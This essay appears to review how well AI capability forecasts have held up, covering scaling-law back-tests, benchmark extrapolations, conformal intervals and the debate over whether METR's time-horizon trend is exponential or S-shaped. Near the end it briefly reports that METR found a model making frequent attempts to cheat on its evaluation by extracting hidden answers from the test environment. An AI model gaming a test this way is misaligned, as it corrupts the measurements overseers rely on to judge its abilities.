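Howe also found weaknesses in this rule by trying to break it. In an artificial language where attending to the preceding token is useful in itself, the alarm sounded in all 10 runs that could not develop induction. Howe removed these false alarms by also requiring an early change in the model's behaviour. Halving either the learning rate or the batch size (the amount of text per training step) made the warning period about 2.3 times as long, so a fixed warning period of 975 steps would have been wrong. Howe's replacement rule predicts that induction will appear at about 1.19 times the step at which the alarm sounded. Intervals based on this rule were correct in all five runs of a further blind test.

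The tests are unusually careful, but they cover only one ability, with a known precursor, in two-layer models. They forecast timing within a run, so a developer cannot use them to predict which abilities a model with a hundred times the compute will have. A leading developer usually has only one run at the largest scale and lacks comparable runs where the ability cannot form, which could reveal false alarms. For most dangerous capabilities, nobody yet knows which internal component to watch.

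## How accurate have past forecasts been?

Some forecasts of loss have been within 1% of the actual value for training runs more than a hundred times larger than any used in the fit. Forecasts of benchmark scores have typically missed by 6 to 12 percentage points over much shorter extrapolations, and occasionally by far more. Most of this evidence comes from back-tests, in which an analyst fits a method to early results and compares its forecasts with later results. The design of a back-test can easily make a method look better than it is.

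### Designing a fair back-test

A method can do well on one division of the data by luck, so it is safer to test it at successive cut-offs, making each forecast from only the results up to that point. These forecasts should also reach as far ahead as the real one, which in the running example is for a model two factors of ten beyond the largest so far. Fitting a line takes at least two models, so the five scores allow only two tests at that distance.

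| Largest model in the fit | Forecast for | Fitted line | Last step continued | Last score repeated | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 10^25 | 31.0% | 31.0% | 16.8% | 33.2% |
| 10^24 | 10^26 | 44.6% | 47.5% | 25.0% | 50.0% |

The line misses by 3.8 points on average. Testing it only one factor of ten ahead would have given an average miss of 2.9 points, which would understate the error in the real task.

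The fitted line's error of 3.8 points needs to be compared with the error of a naive baseline. Continuing the last step in log-odds misses by only 2.3 points, so fitting a line to all the earlier models did not improve the forecast here. Repeating the last score misses by 20.7 points, but that baseline is easy to beat because scores on this benchmark keep rising.

If a method gives intervals, the analyst should count how often they contain the outcome. This takes many forecasts, because even with 20 independent ones, the observed coverage of correct 80% intervals will typically differ from 80% by about nine percentage points. The two forecasts in the table are far too few, and they aren't independent, because the second fit includes all the data from the first.

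Every step of a backtest must also use only information available at the cut-off. If a capability index combines many benchmarks, the analyst has to recompute it at each cut-off without the later models. But analysts already know how the curve continued and may have chosen their formula with that in mind. Publishing a forecast before the training run starts avoids this problem.

Even an accurate forecast may not help with the decision at hand. *DataDecide* (2025) tests how well small experiments predict which of two training data sets will produce the better large model. Ranking the models at one small size got about 80% of the comparisons right, and none of eight scaling-law methods did better for the same compute. A developer who only needs to choose between data sets may therefore not need to extrapolate.

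### Benchmark scores across a factor of ten

Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), by David Owen, was an early systematic back-test. It covered 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute. Owen used two-step prediction, first estimating each model's loss from its size and amount of training text, then predicting its benchmark score from that loss. To test the method, he left out the models with the lowest loss and predicted their scores from the remaining models.

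For overall scores on MMLU and BIG-Bench (a large collection of varied tasks), the average error was six percentage points when forecasting across a tenfold increase in compute, and it grew gradually over longer extrapolations. That is accurate enough for some purposes, but in the running example the line predicts a rise of only about ten points from 10^26 to 10^27 operations.

Single tasks were harder to predict. The error was below 10% for over half of them but much larger for some, especially multiple-choice tasks. This is roughly consistent with the earlier count, in which only 39% of tasks scaled cleanly. The single-task forecasts still beat both chance and a baseline that always predicts the task's average score. They worked badly when the models used to fit the curve had not yet begun to make progress on the task.

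The language models Owen studied predate reasoning training, so the six-point figure comes from a period when pre-training compute accounted for more of the differences between models than it does now.

### Forecasting coding agents

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six forecasting methods on 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size, then tested each method on the second, third and fourth groups, each time fitting it to all the earlier groups. For each test, they recomputed the main capability factor from the data available up to that point. The errors below are for *frontier* models, those that scored higher than every earlier or smaller model.

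| Intermediate measure | Typical error, starting from compute | Typical error, starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 points | 9.5 points |
| Main capability factor | 10.5 points | 8.2 points |

Chatbot Arena is a website that rates models based on users' choices between two models' answers. Using these ratings made forecasts from compute much worse and forecasts from release date better. Some of that difference may be chance, because each group had so few frontier models.

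Pimpale and colleagues used release dates and Arena ratings to forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software problems from real projects. For January 2026, they predicted 54% for agents with a simple scaffold and 87% for agents with the best available one. They expected the best agents to reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027.

The back-test gives only weak support for these numbers. Some of its test periods lasted two months, while the forecasts reached about ten months ahead. It also used benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following, not tasks in which an agent acts over many steps. Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that they have little evidence about longer periods, and warn that their forecasts might be too low because they fitted them mostly to models that predate reasoning training.

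The choice of scaffold can change a score by more than any of the errors in the table. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with the simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. A score of 70% in January 2026 would have been 16 points above one forecast and 17 points below the other. Testing either forecast requires knowing how much effort went into the scaffold.

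In February 2026, just after the target date, OpenAI reported that SWE-bench Verified had flawed tests and contaminated problems, which models had already seen in training. Leaderboard scores from early 2026 are therefore a poor test of the forecasts. Flawed tests can lower a score by rejecting correct solutions, while contamination raises it. An agent could score 87% without being able to solve 87% of similar new problems, and a lower score would not prove that ability had grown more slowly than the trend.

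Defects like these distort forecasts most near the top of the scale. The sigmoid in Pimpale and colleagues' forecast has a ceiling of 100%. If faulty tests made one problem in ten impossible to pass, the ceiling would be 90%, and the same curve would reach 78% instead of 87%, even if the agents' ability developed exactly as predicted. The two curves would differ little at low scores, so the error would become noticeable only as agents approached the top.

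For RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering, they expected agents to match the expert baseline around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. An interval of nearly eight years will probably contain the outcome, but it is of little use for planning.

### Testing a compute curve on later models

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* forecasts the best score that developers can realistically reach with a given amount of pre-training compute, because later training can change scores even when that compute stays the same. It fits a sigmoid to the 98th percentile of scores among models with the same compute.

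To fit a percentile, one replaces the squared error with the *pinball loss*. For a model with score y and a curve at height q, this is

τ·(y − q) if y is above q, and (1 − τ)·(q − y) if y is below q

With τ = 0.98, a model above the curve costs 49 times as much per point as a model below it. The total is lowest when about 2% of the models lie above the curve. (The paper uses a slightly smoothed version.)

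The back-test divided models on a public leaderboard into four periods ending in March 2025, the last three of which lasted three months each. It fitted the curve to each period and counted how many models in the next period stayed below it. On four of the six benchmarks, the share that did was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. But only 2% of models should exceed the curve, so an error of two points could mean that twice as many did.

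The average coverage error across all six benchmarks was 2.2 points for the sigmoid, 2.4 for a more flexible curve and 3.6 for a constant that ignored compute. By this measure, knowing the compute helped only moderately.

The test also left out new models outside the compute range of the models used in the fit, to avoid extrapolation. It therefore shows whether the relation between compute and scores stays the same over time, but not whether the curve holds at larger scales. In a longer test, the researchers evaluated about 2,400 more models released between April 2024 and March 2026. The old curves still lay above the best new scores on most benchmarks. The main exception was MATH Lvl 5, a set of difficult mathematics problems, where new models with large amounts of compute scored above the curve.

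Such drift can be large. The paper separately estimates that, between the earliest and latest dates in its data, the 98th percentile score for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Lvl 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Better methods account for only part of the rise, because these figures hold the number of parameters fixed but not the compute, and newer small models often train on much more text. Still, early forecasts of small models' scores based on size alone would have been far too low.

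### A neural network as forecaster

Forecasters can train a neural network on many past scaling curves to predict new ones, instead of choosing a formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* did this with 144 training runs of models between 90 million and 1 billion parameters. The network receives a model's benchmark scores from the first 20% of a run and the probabilities the model assigns to individual pieces of text. It predicts the scores for the rest of the run. On 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a logistic formula that converts loss into accuracy.

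The comparison favoured the formula by giving it the true later losses, which a forecaster would have to predict. It also favoured the network by giving it the early scores of the run it was predicting, and those scores seem to explain most of the improvement. The errors below are averages over ten standard benchmarks.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Always predict the task's average score | 5.5 points |
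| Logistic formula with the true loss | 3.6 points |
| Neural network with early scores only | 2.1 points |
| Neural network with early scores and text probabilities | 1.8 points |

Simply repeating the last score from the observed part of the run would have been a harder baseline than the task's average.

Whether this counts as extrapolation depends on the axis. Going from 20% to 100% of a run is a fivefold increase in compute, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. When the test run differed from the training runs only in its random seed, the network's training data already included complete runs of similar models. The tests on the Pythia family were harder, since its largest model has 12 billion parameters, 12 times as many as any in the training data. The network still did better than the formulas, whose errors were about four times as large as on runs with a new seed.

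In every case, though, the developer had already completed a fifth of the run. Applying this method to the 10^28-operation model in the running example would first require 2 × 10^27 operations, which is 20 times the compute of the largest existing model. The network can therefore only help a developer decide whether to continue a run that has already started.

### Loss forecasts far beyond the fit

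The most impressive forecasts are of loss in carefully controlled series of models trained at increasing scale. *About Delphi* describes a 2026 forecast by Marin, a team that develops language models in the open. Marin fitted a scaling law to small Delphi models and published its forecast before training the largest one, which used 10^23 operations. The forecast was within 0.2% of the final loss, although that run used over 300 times as much compute as the largest in the fit.

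A percentage error in forecast loss needs a baseline because loss changes slowly. Under the repeated Chinchilla fit, loss would fall from about 2.42 to about 2.03 over that distance. Those constants come from different data, but they suggest that a forecaster who assumed no improvement would have been off by nearly 20%, which is far larger than an error of 0.2%.

*Meta Models* (2026) independently checks forecasts for seven large Delphi runs, three each with 10^21 and 10^22 operations and one with 10^23. Marin's forecasts had an average error of 0.018, or somewhat under 1%. If both sources refer to the same measure of loss, Marin's forecast for the largest run was more accurate than its average for the nearer ones, so it probably involved some luck. An ordinary Chinchilla formula fitted to the small runs had an average error of 0.149, eight times as large, so a clean ladder of small runs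 did not by itself guarantee a good forecast.

The paper's own method did better still, with an average error of 0.009. It used a neural network to predict the Chinchilla formula's errors, then corrected the formula's forecast. Without the formula, the network's error rose to 0.053, so even this flexible method relied on a simple curve to extrapolate. Unlike Marin's forecast, this was a back-test, run after the results were public.

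A second forecast by Marin was for a *mixture-of-experts* model, which activates only some of its parameters for each piece of text. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, reports that the team predicted a loss of 2.252 before training and that the actual loss was lower.

The approach also works outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a scaling law to models of particle-physics data, trying several learning rates and random seeds at each scale and keeping the best run. It then predicted the losses of five new models with up to 113 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. The average error was 0.26% and the largest was 0.66%.

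Forecasts are less accurate when the data are less controlled. Bryant and Liu found typical errors of about 2% to 10% for the Chinchilla formula on published language-model runs. The choice of runs affects accuracy even for Delphi. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* lets readers lower the maximum scale used to fit Delphi models that had an additional phase of training, and the forecasts get worse as the range of scales in the fit shrinks.

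Benchmark scores were hard to predict even though the loss forecast was accurate. On the same Delphi ladder, the ordinary sigmoid that van Adrichem and colleagues compared with their hinted forecasts was 13 points too low on GSM8K, about half the actual score. Including models trained with up to 10^22 operations shortened the extrapolation from a thousandfold to tenfold but reduced the error by only one point. Nearly all the smaller models still scored close to zero, so the added data gave little information about the later rise.

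### Conformal intervals

A forecaster can use past errors to set the width of a forecast's interval. *Conformal prediction* does this with a guarantee that doesn't require the fitted formula to be right. Bryant and Liu recommend a version of it for scaling laws.

1. Fit the formula to some of the data and record the sizes of its errors on n other results.
2. Sort these errors and take the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1) × 0.95, rounded up, for a 95% interval.
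3. Add that error to the new forecast and subtract it to get the interval.

The guarantee requires the new error and the n old ones to be *exchangeable*, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. The probability that the new error is among the k smallest is then k/(n + 1), which is at least 95%. This argument needs at least 19 past errors to guarantee a 95% interval, and with four it can guarantee at most 80%.

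Errors at larger scales are usually not exchangeable with errors inside the data. *Meta Models* left out one compute budget at a time from the small runs and predicted it from the others, with an average error of 0.0044. At 10^23 operations, the error was 0.032, about seven times as large. If errors are normally distributed and the new one is typically seven times the size of the old ones, a nominal 95% interval based on the old errors would contain the outcome only about 22% of the time.

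The forecaster can instead collect errors from past forecasts that reached equally far ahead. The running example has two such errors, of 2.2 and 5.4 points. Two errors can support a confidence level of at most 67%, with an interval of 70.7% plus or minus 5.4 points, or about 65% to 76%. Even that level holds only if the curve becomes no harder to predict, as with any hold-out test. Pooling errors from other benchmarks would allow a higher level, but only if this benchmark is exchangeable with them.

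Intervals can still work well in practice. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* used a different method, and its intervals meant to contain 80% of outcomes contained 77.6%. This is good evidence that such intervals work for similar runs extrapolated over similar distances, but it doesn't guarantee that they will work for a much larger model.

### Adding judgement to the curve

Human experts can consider factors that a fitted curve ignores, such as a new training method or a planned change in the data. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) examines whether language models can use such information to forecast training runs. In one worked example, Claude Opus 5 received the start of a small model's loss curve, a description of the run and some of its code. Its average error was 0.045, compared with 0.58 when it received only the curve and 1.24 for a forecast that repeated the last value.

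All eight outcomes in that example fell inside the model's 80% intervals. If the outcomes were independent, correct intervals would contain all eight 17% of the time, so this result isn't strong evidence that the intervals were right. One example also can't show how often the extra information helps. But the gap between 0.045 and 0.58 suggests that the curve alone can leave out most of what a forecaster needs to know.

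An expert panel's forecasts can be compared with an extrapolated curve only if both predict the same score, on the same date and with the same scaffold. Even then, the two are not independent, because experts look at published trend lines, and a panel that does no better than the curve may have copied it.

### High or low, and how far ahead

Some forecasts were too optimistic and others too pessimistic. Forecasts were too optimistic when the formula left out a limit. Zhao and Ren found that a power law without a floor predicted too low a loss for the largest Pythia model. The same happens with the Delphi models that had additional training. Sigmoids fitted to near-zero scores can also be far too optimistic, by 88 points in the extreme case from van Adrichem and colleagues described earlier.

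Forecasts were too pessimistic when methods improved or when small models' scores did not show their progress. The best mathematics scores rose above the curve fitted to older models, the largest Delphi model did much better on GSM8K than the ordinary sigmoid predicted, and Marin's mixture-of-experts model did better than forecast. Forecasts of benchmark scores seem to be too low somewhat more often than too high, but the tests are too few and too different to estimate how much more often.

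The distance of a forecast explains less of its error than one might expect.

| Forecast | Distance beyond the fitted data | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Later scores in the same run (*Neural Neural Scaling Laws*) | Up to 5 times the compute | 2.0 points on average |
| Overall benchmark scores (Epoch AI) | 10 times the compute | 6 points on average |
| GSM8K with an ordinary sigmoid (van Adrichem and colleagues) | 10 times the compute | 12 points |
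| GSM8K with an ordinary sigmoid (van Adrichem and colleagues) | 1,000 times the compute | 13 points |
| Loss in particle physics (*Predict before you train*) | Up to 113 times the compute | 0.26% on average |
| Loss of the largest Delphi model (Marin) | Over 300 times the compute | 0.2% |

The quantity being forecast and the control over the training runs seem to matter more than how far the forecast extrapolates. Within a single method, errors usually grow with distance, but not at a steady rate. The corrected Chinchilla forecasts in *Meta Models* had average errors of 0.005 at 3 times the largest compute used in the fit, 0.006 at 33 times and 0.032 at 333 times. Only one run was available at the largest scale, so chance may have exaggerated the final increase. Even so, a developer who had checked the method at 33 times the compute would have had no warning of that increase.

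## Can the data tell exponential growth from an S-shaped curve?

Exponential growth and an S-shaped curve cannot be reliably distinguished using only data from before the curve bends. An S-shaped curve is almost exactly exponential at first, so both shapes can fit the same past results even when their forecasts a year ahead differ sevenfold. Once the curve has passed its midpoint, results from a few more models should settle the question, if the tests are still hard enough to measure those models.

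The best-known example is METR's series of 50% time horizons. Some forecasters extend its exponential growth to month-long tasks within a few years, while others think the same data are compatible with a plateau.

### How METR calculates the trend

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure, and until 2026 METR kept to the same two steps. The first step, as described earlier, fits a curve to one AI model's success rates on tasks of different lengths. The curve is a logistic regression on the task length t:

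P(success) = σ(β·(ln h − ln t))

Here σ is the standard sigmoid and h is the model's 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. On this curve, the model succeeds 80% of the time at tasks of length h·(1/4)^(1/β).

For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. These estimates give a β of about 0.6, so doubling the length of a task lowers the log-odds of success by 0.41, which would reduce a 50% chance of success to 40%.

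The second step treats these horizons as exact and fits a straight line through their logarithms, using only models that were at the frontier when they came out:

ln h = a + b·(release date)

A straight line on a logarithmic axis means exponential growth, with a doubling time of ln 2/b. Two S-shaped curves come up in this discussion. The sigmoid in the first step relates one model's success to task length, and hardly anyone objects to using a curve of this kind there. The dispute is over the second step, where the question is whether the horizon itself will follow a sigmoid over time.

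### Why an early sigmoid looks exponential

A sigmoid trend in the horizon has the form

h(t) = K/(1 + e^(−r·(t − t₀)))

where t is now the date, K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate and t₀ is the inflection point. At t₀ the horizon is half the ceiling, and after that it gains fewer hours each month. Long before t₀, the curve is nearly the same as the exponential K·e^(r·(t − t₀)). The ratio of the sigmoid to that exponential is exactly 1 − h/K, so a horizon at 1% of the ceiling is 1% below the exponential, and a horizon at 10% of the ceiling is 10% below it.

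Doubling an S-shaped curve's ceiling and moving its inflection point one doubling time later barely changes the early part of the curve. Early data therefore provide very little information about the ceiling.

According to METR, the error bars on a single model's horizon have usually been about a factor of two in each direction. The sigmoid doesn't fall a factor of two below the exponential until the inflection point, but the gap then widens quickly. The table assumes an early doubling time of four months.

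| Time | Horizon as a share of the ceiling | Exponential divided by sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months before the inflection | 20% | 1.25 |
| At the inflection | 50% | 2 |
| 4 months after | 67% | 3 |
| 8 months after | 80% | 5 |
| 12 months after | 89% | 9 |

In practice it takes somewhat longer to notice the bend, because the forecaster has to estimate the exponential from the same data, and refitting moves the curve closer to the data.

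METR gives two reasons for not fitting a logistic trend. Small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes", and growth has shown no sign of slowing. The second reason is weaker, because an S-shaped curve would show almost no slowing at this stage either. The data can rule out some shapes, though. For models released up to March 2025, METR's exponential fitted much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola.

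We can learn little about a ceiling from the time horizons of four frontier models from 2025. In January 2026, METR estimated the horizons of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 60, 121, 214 and 320 minutes. We can fit an exponential to these values by least squares on the logarithm of the horizon h, and two sigmoids with fixed ceilings K by least squares on the log-odds of h/K.

| Fitted curve | Largest miss at the four models | Forecast for November 2026 |
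|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 23% | 49 hours |
| Sigmoid with a ceiling of 67 hours | 23% | 31 hours |
| Sigmoid with a ceiling of 6.7 hours | 13% | 6.6 hours |

All the misses are far smaller than the error bars. The sigmoid with the low ceiling fits best because growth seemed to be slowing. The implied doubling time between successive models rose from 50 days to 137 and then 188. Opus 4.6 then came out with a horizon of about 12 hours, nearly twice that ceiling, so the apparent slowdown was probably noise.

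Exponential and S-shaped growth remain hard to tell apart even when the analysis uses every task result instead of four horizons. A joint statistical model of task difficulty and AI ability can let ability rise along a straight line, a quadratic, a power law or a curve with a ceiling. All four fit METR's data about equally well, with or without the AI models from before 2023, but they give very different forecasts. A forecaster's choice among them therefore depends mostly on prior beliefs.

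### A sigmoid fitted to METR's data

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a sigmoid to 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. They concluded that the data supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth, and wrote that data alone cannot rule out either. They said they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

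A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. Two of the models in the fit, o3 and Grok 4, came out around the inflection date, with horizons of 94 and 109 minutes on the task suite METR used at the time. The implied ceiling is therefore roughly 200 minutes.

Later models soon passed the fitted ceiling. Opus 4.5, which came out in the same month as the last model in the fit, had a horizon of 289 minutes on the old suite. The fit omits it, although METR had added it to its chart in December 2025, before the preprint. Opus 4.6 followed at about 12 hours, and then Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR changed its task suite in between, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, but raising the ceiling by the same percentage brings it to only about five hours.

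This refutes one fitted curve but not the idea of an S-shape, because a sigmoid with a ceiling of 100 hours would fit all these results well. Nobody can rule out an S-shape while the horizon is still rising, so the idea alone gives no forecast.

### How the loss function affected the comparison

Ge and colleagues note that METR's straight line accounted for 98% of the variation in log horizon. Because the horizons range from seconds to hours, a line that fits this well can still typically miss by about 40%. Ge and colleagues compared the curves by their mean squared error in the horizon itself, apparently in minutes, rather than its logarithm.

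| Curve | What the fit optimized | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | Squared error of the horizon | 27 |
| Sigmoids for base ability and reasoning | Likelihood of the task results | 204 |
| METR's exponential | Squared error of the log horizon | 340 |
| Splines for base ability and reasoning | Likelihood of the task results | 512 |
| Exponentials for base ability and reasoning | Likelihood of the task results | 2,875 |

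The single sigmoid has an advantage because it is the only curve fitted to minimize the error in the last column. It also has three parameters, compared with two for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that differences in loss functions and parameters make the comparison unfair, and that they evaluated every curve on the data used to fit it.

The model in the last row, which has two exponentials, has more than eight times the error of METR's single exponential. It should fit at least as well, because it can come as close as one likes to the single exponential by shrinking the contribution of reasoning to almost nothing. The difference must therefore come from the loss function (or from the fit's starting assumptions about the parameters), so the table cannot show that a sigmoid describes progress better than an exponential.

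Squared error in minutes also gives old models almost no influence on the fit. On the old task suite, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and GPT-5.1 Codex Max had a horizon of 173 minutes. Predicting double GPT-4's horizon adds about 29 to the sum of squared errors, while a 10% error for GPT-5.1 Codex Max adds about 300. On a logarithmic scale, the GPT-4 error would instead add about 50 times as much as the GPT-5.1 Codex Max error. A sigmoid fitted in minutes therefore depends mostly on the last few models, which is why a year of roughly linear gains in minutes could place the inflection in mid-2025.

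### A product of sigmoids

Ge and colleagues also offer a reason to expect a plateau. They attribute recent progress to two technologies whose effects multiply:

h = γ₁·base(d)·(1 + γ₂·reasoning(d))

Here d is the release date, base(d) and reasoning(d) are sigmoids, and the reasoning term applies only to models trained to reason. In this account, the gains from larger models and more data had begun to level off when reasoning training was introduced and kept growth going.

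They prove a theorem about a simplified version, with k technologies whose inflections are evenly spaced:

f(x) = σ(x − α)·σ(x − 2α)·…·σ(x − kα), with α ≥ 2

Before x = 0, this product is proportional to e^(kx) to within a factor of five. After the last inflection, at kα, it stays between 1/4 and 1. Each technology adds about 1 to the growth rate of f until its inflection and almost nothing afterwards, so with three technologies the rate falls from 3 to 2, then to 1, then to 0. On a logarithmic axis the curve looks like a parabola that gradually flattens.

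Growth can only slow down in this simplified version, so the theorem doesn't explain why METR's doubling time got shorter after 2024, the most striking feature of the data. The fitted formula can, because its "1 +" means that reasoning at first multiplies the horizon by barely more than 1 and affects the growth rate later.

The fit dates the inflection in base ability to 21 November 2024 and the one in reasoning to 6 June 2026. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. That exponential was too slow, because if it starts from 173 minutes in November 2025 and doubles every 196 days, it reaches only about six and a half hours by July 2026, and Opus 4.6 had already reached 12 hours in February. So both forecasts were probably too low even before they were expected to diverge.

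Ge and colleagues say their formula assumes a plateau unless another breakthrough arrives. The disagreement is therefore about whether and when another advance as important as reasoning training will come, and the time-horizon series contains no information about that.

### What to expect when the mechanism is unknown

Scott Alexander replied on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He agrees that every exponential eventually levels off, but argues that we can't infer from this when it will happen. His examples include the UN, which kept projecting that birth rates would stop falling, and energy forecasters, who kept predicting that solar power would stop growing. He also describes the fit by Ge and colleagues as a failed prediction, which is a little unfair given their stated aim.

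He recommends modelling the causes of a trend where possible. For a trend that nobody understands, he proposes *Lindy's Law*, the rule that a process will on average last about as long again as it has lasted already. The reasoning is that we probably aren't observing the trend at a special moment. If the trend has lasted a years and we are equally likely to be at any point in its life, then

P(the trend lasts at least s more years) = a/(a + s)

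This is a Pareto distribution, and the median remaining life is a. Alexander dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, which makes it seven years old. The chance that it lasts at least two more years is 7/9, so the chance that it ends sooner is 22%.

I think the best answer to this argument uses his own rule that the clock should start when the trend last changed shape. METR's doubling time changed around 2024, about two years before he wrote, so a = 2 and the chance of another change within two years is 50%. The chance of a change within one year is one in eight if the trend began in 2019 and one in three if it began in 2024. Continued growth at the current rate is the best single guess in both cases, but the forecaster should give the alternatives much more weight if the trend began in 2024.

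The trend can also change shape by accelerating, so neither figure is the probability of a plateau. Forecasters also know something about the causes of this trend. Alexander mentions that they can estimate how long data centre construction can continue at its present rate. A limit on spending is a better reason to expect a bend than the general fact that exponentials end, and forecasters can estimate roughly when it will take effect.

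Alexander puts the burden of proof on people who predict a plateau. That seems right for someone who insists that AI will never reach a certain level, but it is less convincing for someone who only wants a wider forecast interval. Under Alexander's own rule, even a seven-year-old trend has a substantial chance of ending soon.

### Which years to fit

A forecaster who accepts exponential growth still has to choose how many years of data to use. In January 2026, METR published doubling times for three periods. The table applies each one to Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025. The last column shows when the horizon would reach 167 hours, which METR counts as a month of human work.

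| Models used in the fit | Doubling time | Horizon in November 2026 | Month-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 93 hours | February 2027 |

The forecasts for November 2026 differ almost fivefold, although they assume the same curve shape and start from the same model. The usual confidence interval doesn't include this uncertainty. For the fit since 2023, METR gives a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time, which corresponds to a time horizon of 26 to 57 hours a year later. The other two forecasts fall outside that range.

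The disagreement looks smaller when we compare dates. The three lines reach month-long tasks within about a year and a half of one another, all earlier than METR's original forecast of 2030. This comparison may be more useful to someone planning safeguards.

The measured growth rate also depends on the choice of tasks. In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks. This lowered the estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised those of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%. As a result, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

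*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives a possible reason for some of the rapid growth. It re-estimates the horizons of 26 AI models without assuming that a task's difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time humans need for it. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones, so a small gain in ability can move a model's horizon through this range. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Since the leading models' horizons crossed that range during 2024, a line fitted from 2024 may exaggerate how fast ability was rising.

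A later result allows a rough check of the three lines. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a human about a working week. When Astra came out in September 2026, the three lines would have been at about 14, 24 and 49 hours. If a working week is 40 hours, the fastest line was closest, but the evidence is second-hand and METR had changed its tasks again by then.

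Faisal also gives a current doubling time of about 3.6 months (110 days). That is longer than the 89 days since 2024 and shorter than the 131 days since 2023, so recent data do not support using the shortest available window as a general rule.

The curve could also bend upwards. One of METR's authors thinks there is a good argument that growth must eventually become faster than exponential, because a system able to do everything humans can do would have an infinite time horizon. But forecasts are very sensitive to how soon and how strongly this happens. METR notes that in the timelines model of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, changing one parameter for this speed-up can move the forecast arrival of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050. There is little data for estimating that parameter.

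### Too few long tasks

To detect a bend, METR has to measure the strongest models well, but its task suite measures those models worst. In March 2026, METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon under several reasonable alternatives.

| Analysis | 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | 9 hours |
| Correction for noise in the task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
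| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks and correction for noise | 5 hours 20 minutes |

In the second row, the model's horizon falls even though its record improves. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten the whole fitted curve. The flatter curve crosses 50% at a greater task length, and the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours to pull the estimate back down.

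METR found that about 80% of its estimates of task length were within a factor of four of the true length. With this much noise, the tasks that appear longest are likely to be shorter than estimated, which inflates the horizons of models that can do them. The correction for this is similar to the one statisticians use for other extreme values, but METR calls its size very uncertain.

Even the largest of these changes is modest on a logarithmic axis. Going from 12 hours to 5 hours 20 minutes removes about 1.2 doublings, which is less than five months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) similarly found that including the uncertainty in human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain. For example, taking failed human attempts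 into account raised them by 28% to 47%.

An error that affects all horizons equally moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope, but one that affects only long tasks can create or hide a bend. Using stronger human testers for harder tasks would cause the second kind of error, and ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had done so. In January 2026, METR had timed humans on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. If the other 26 take half as long as estimated, the strongest models' horizons could be nearly double their true values while GPT-4's would hardly change, so part of the apparent acceleration would come from the estimation error.

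Saturation is a more basic difficulty. When a model completes nearly all the tasks, its measured horizon can't rise much further, even if its ability does. The resulting plateau would look just like the top of an S-shaped curve. METR began warning in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The next models were hard to measure for other reasons too. In June, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's result depended heavily on how its frequent attempts to cheat were treated, such as by extracting hidden answers from the test environment. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5's capabilities on just five tasks, including a competition to train a small language model quickly. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the last logged update to METR's chart as of early October was from 8 May. The public series therefore had no new points during the months when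 the product of sigmoids predicted a bend.

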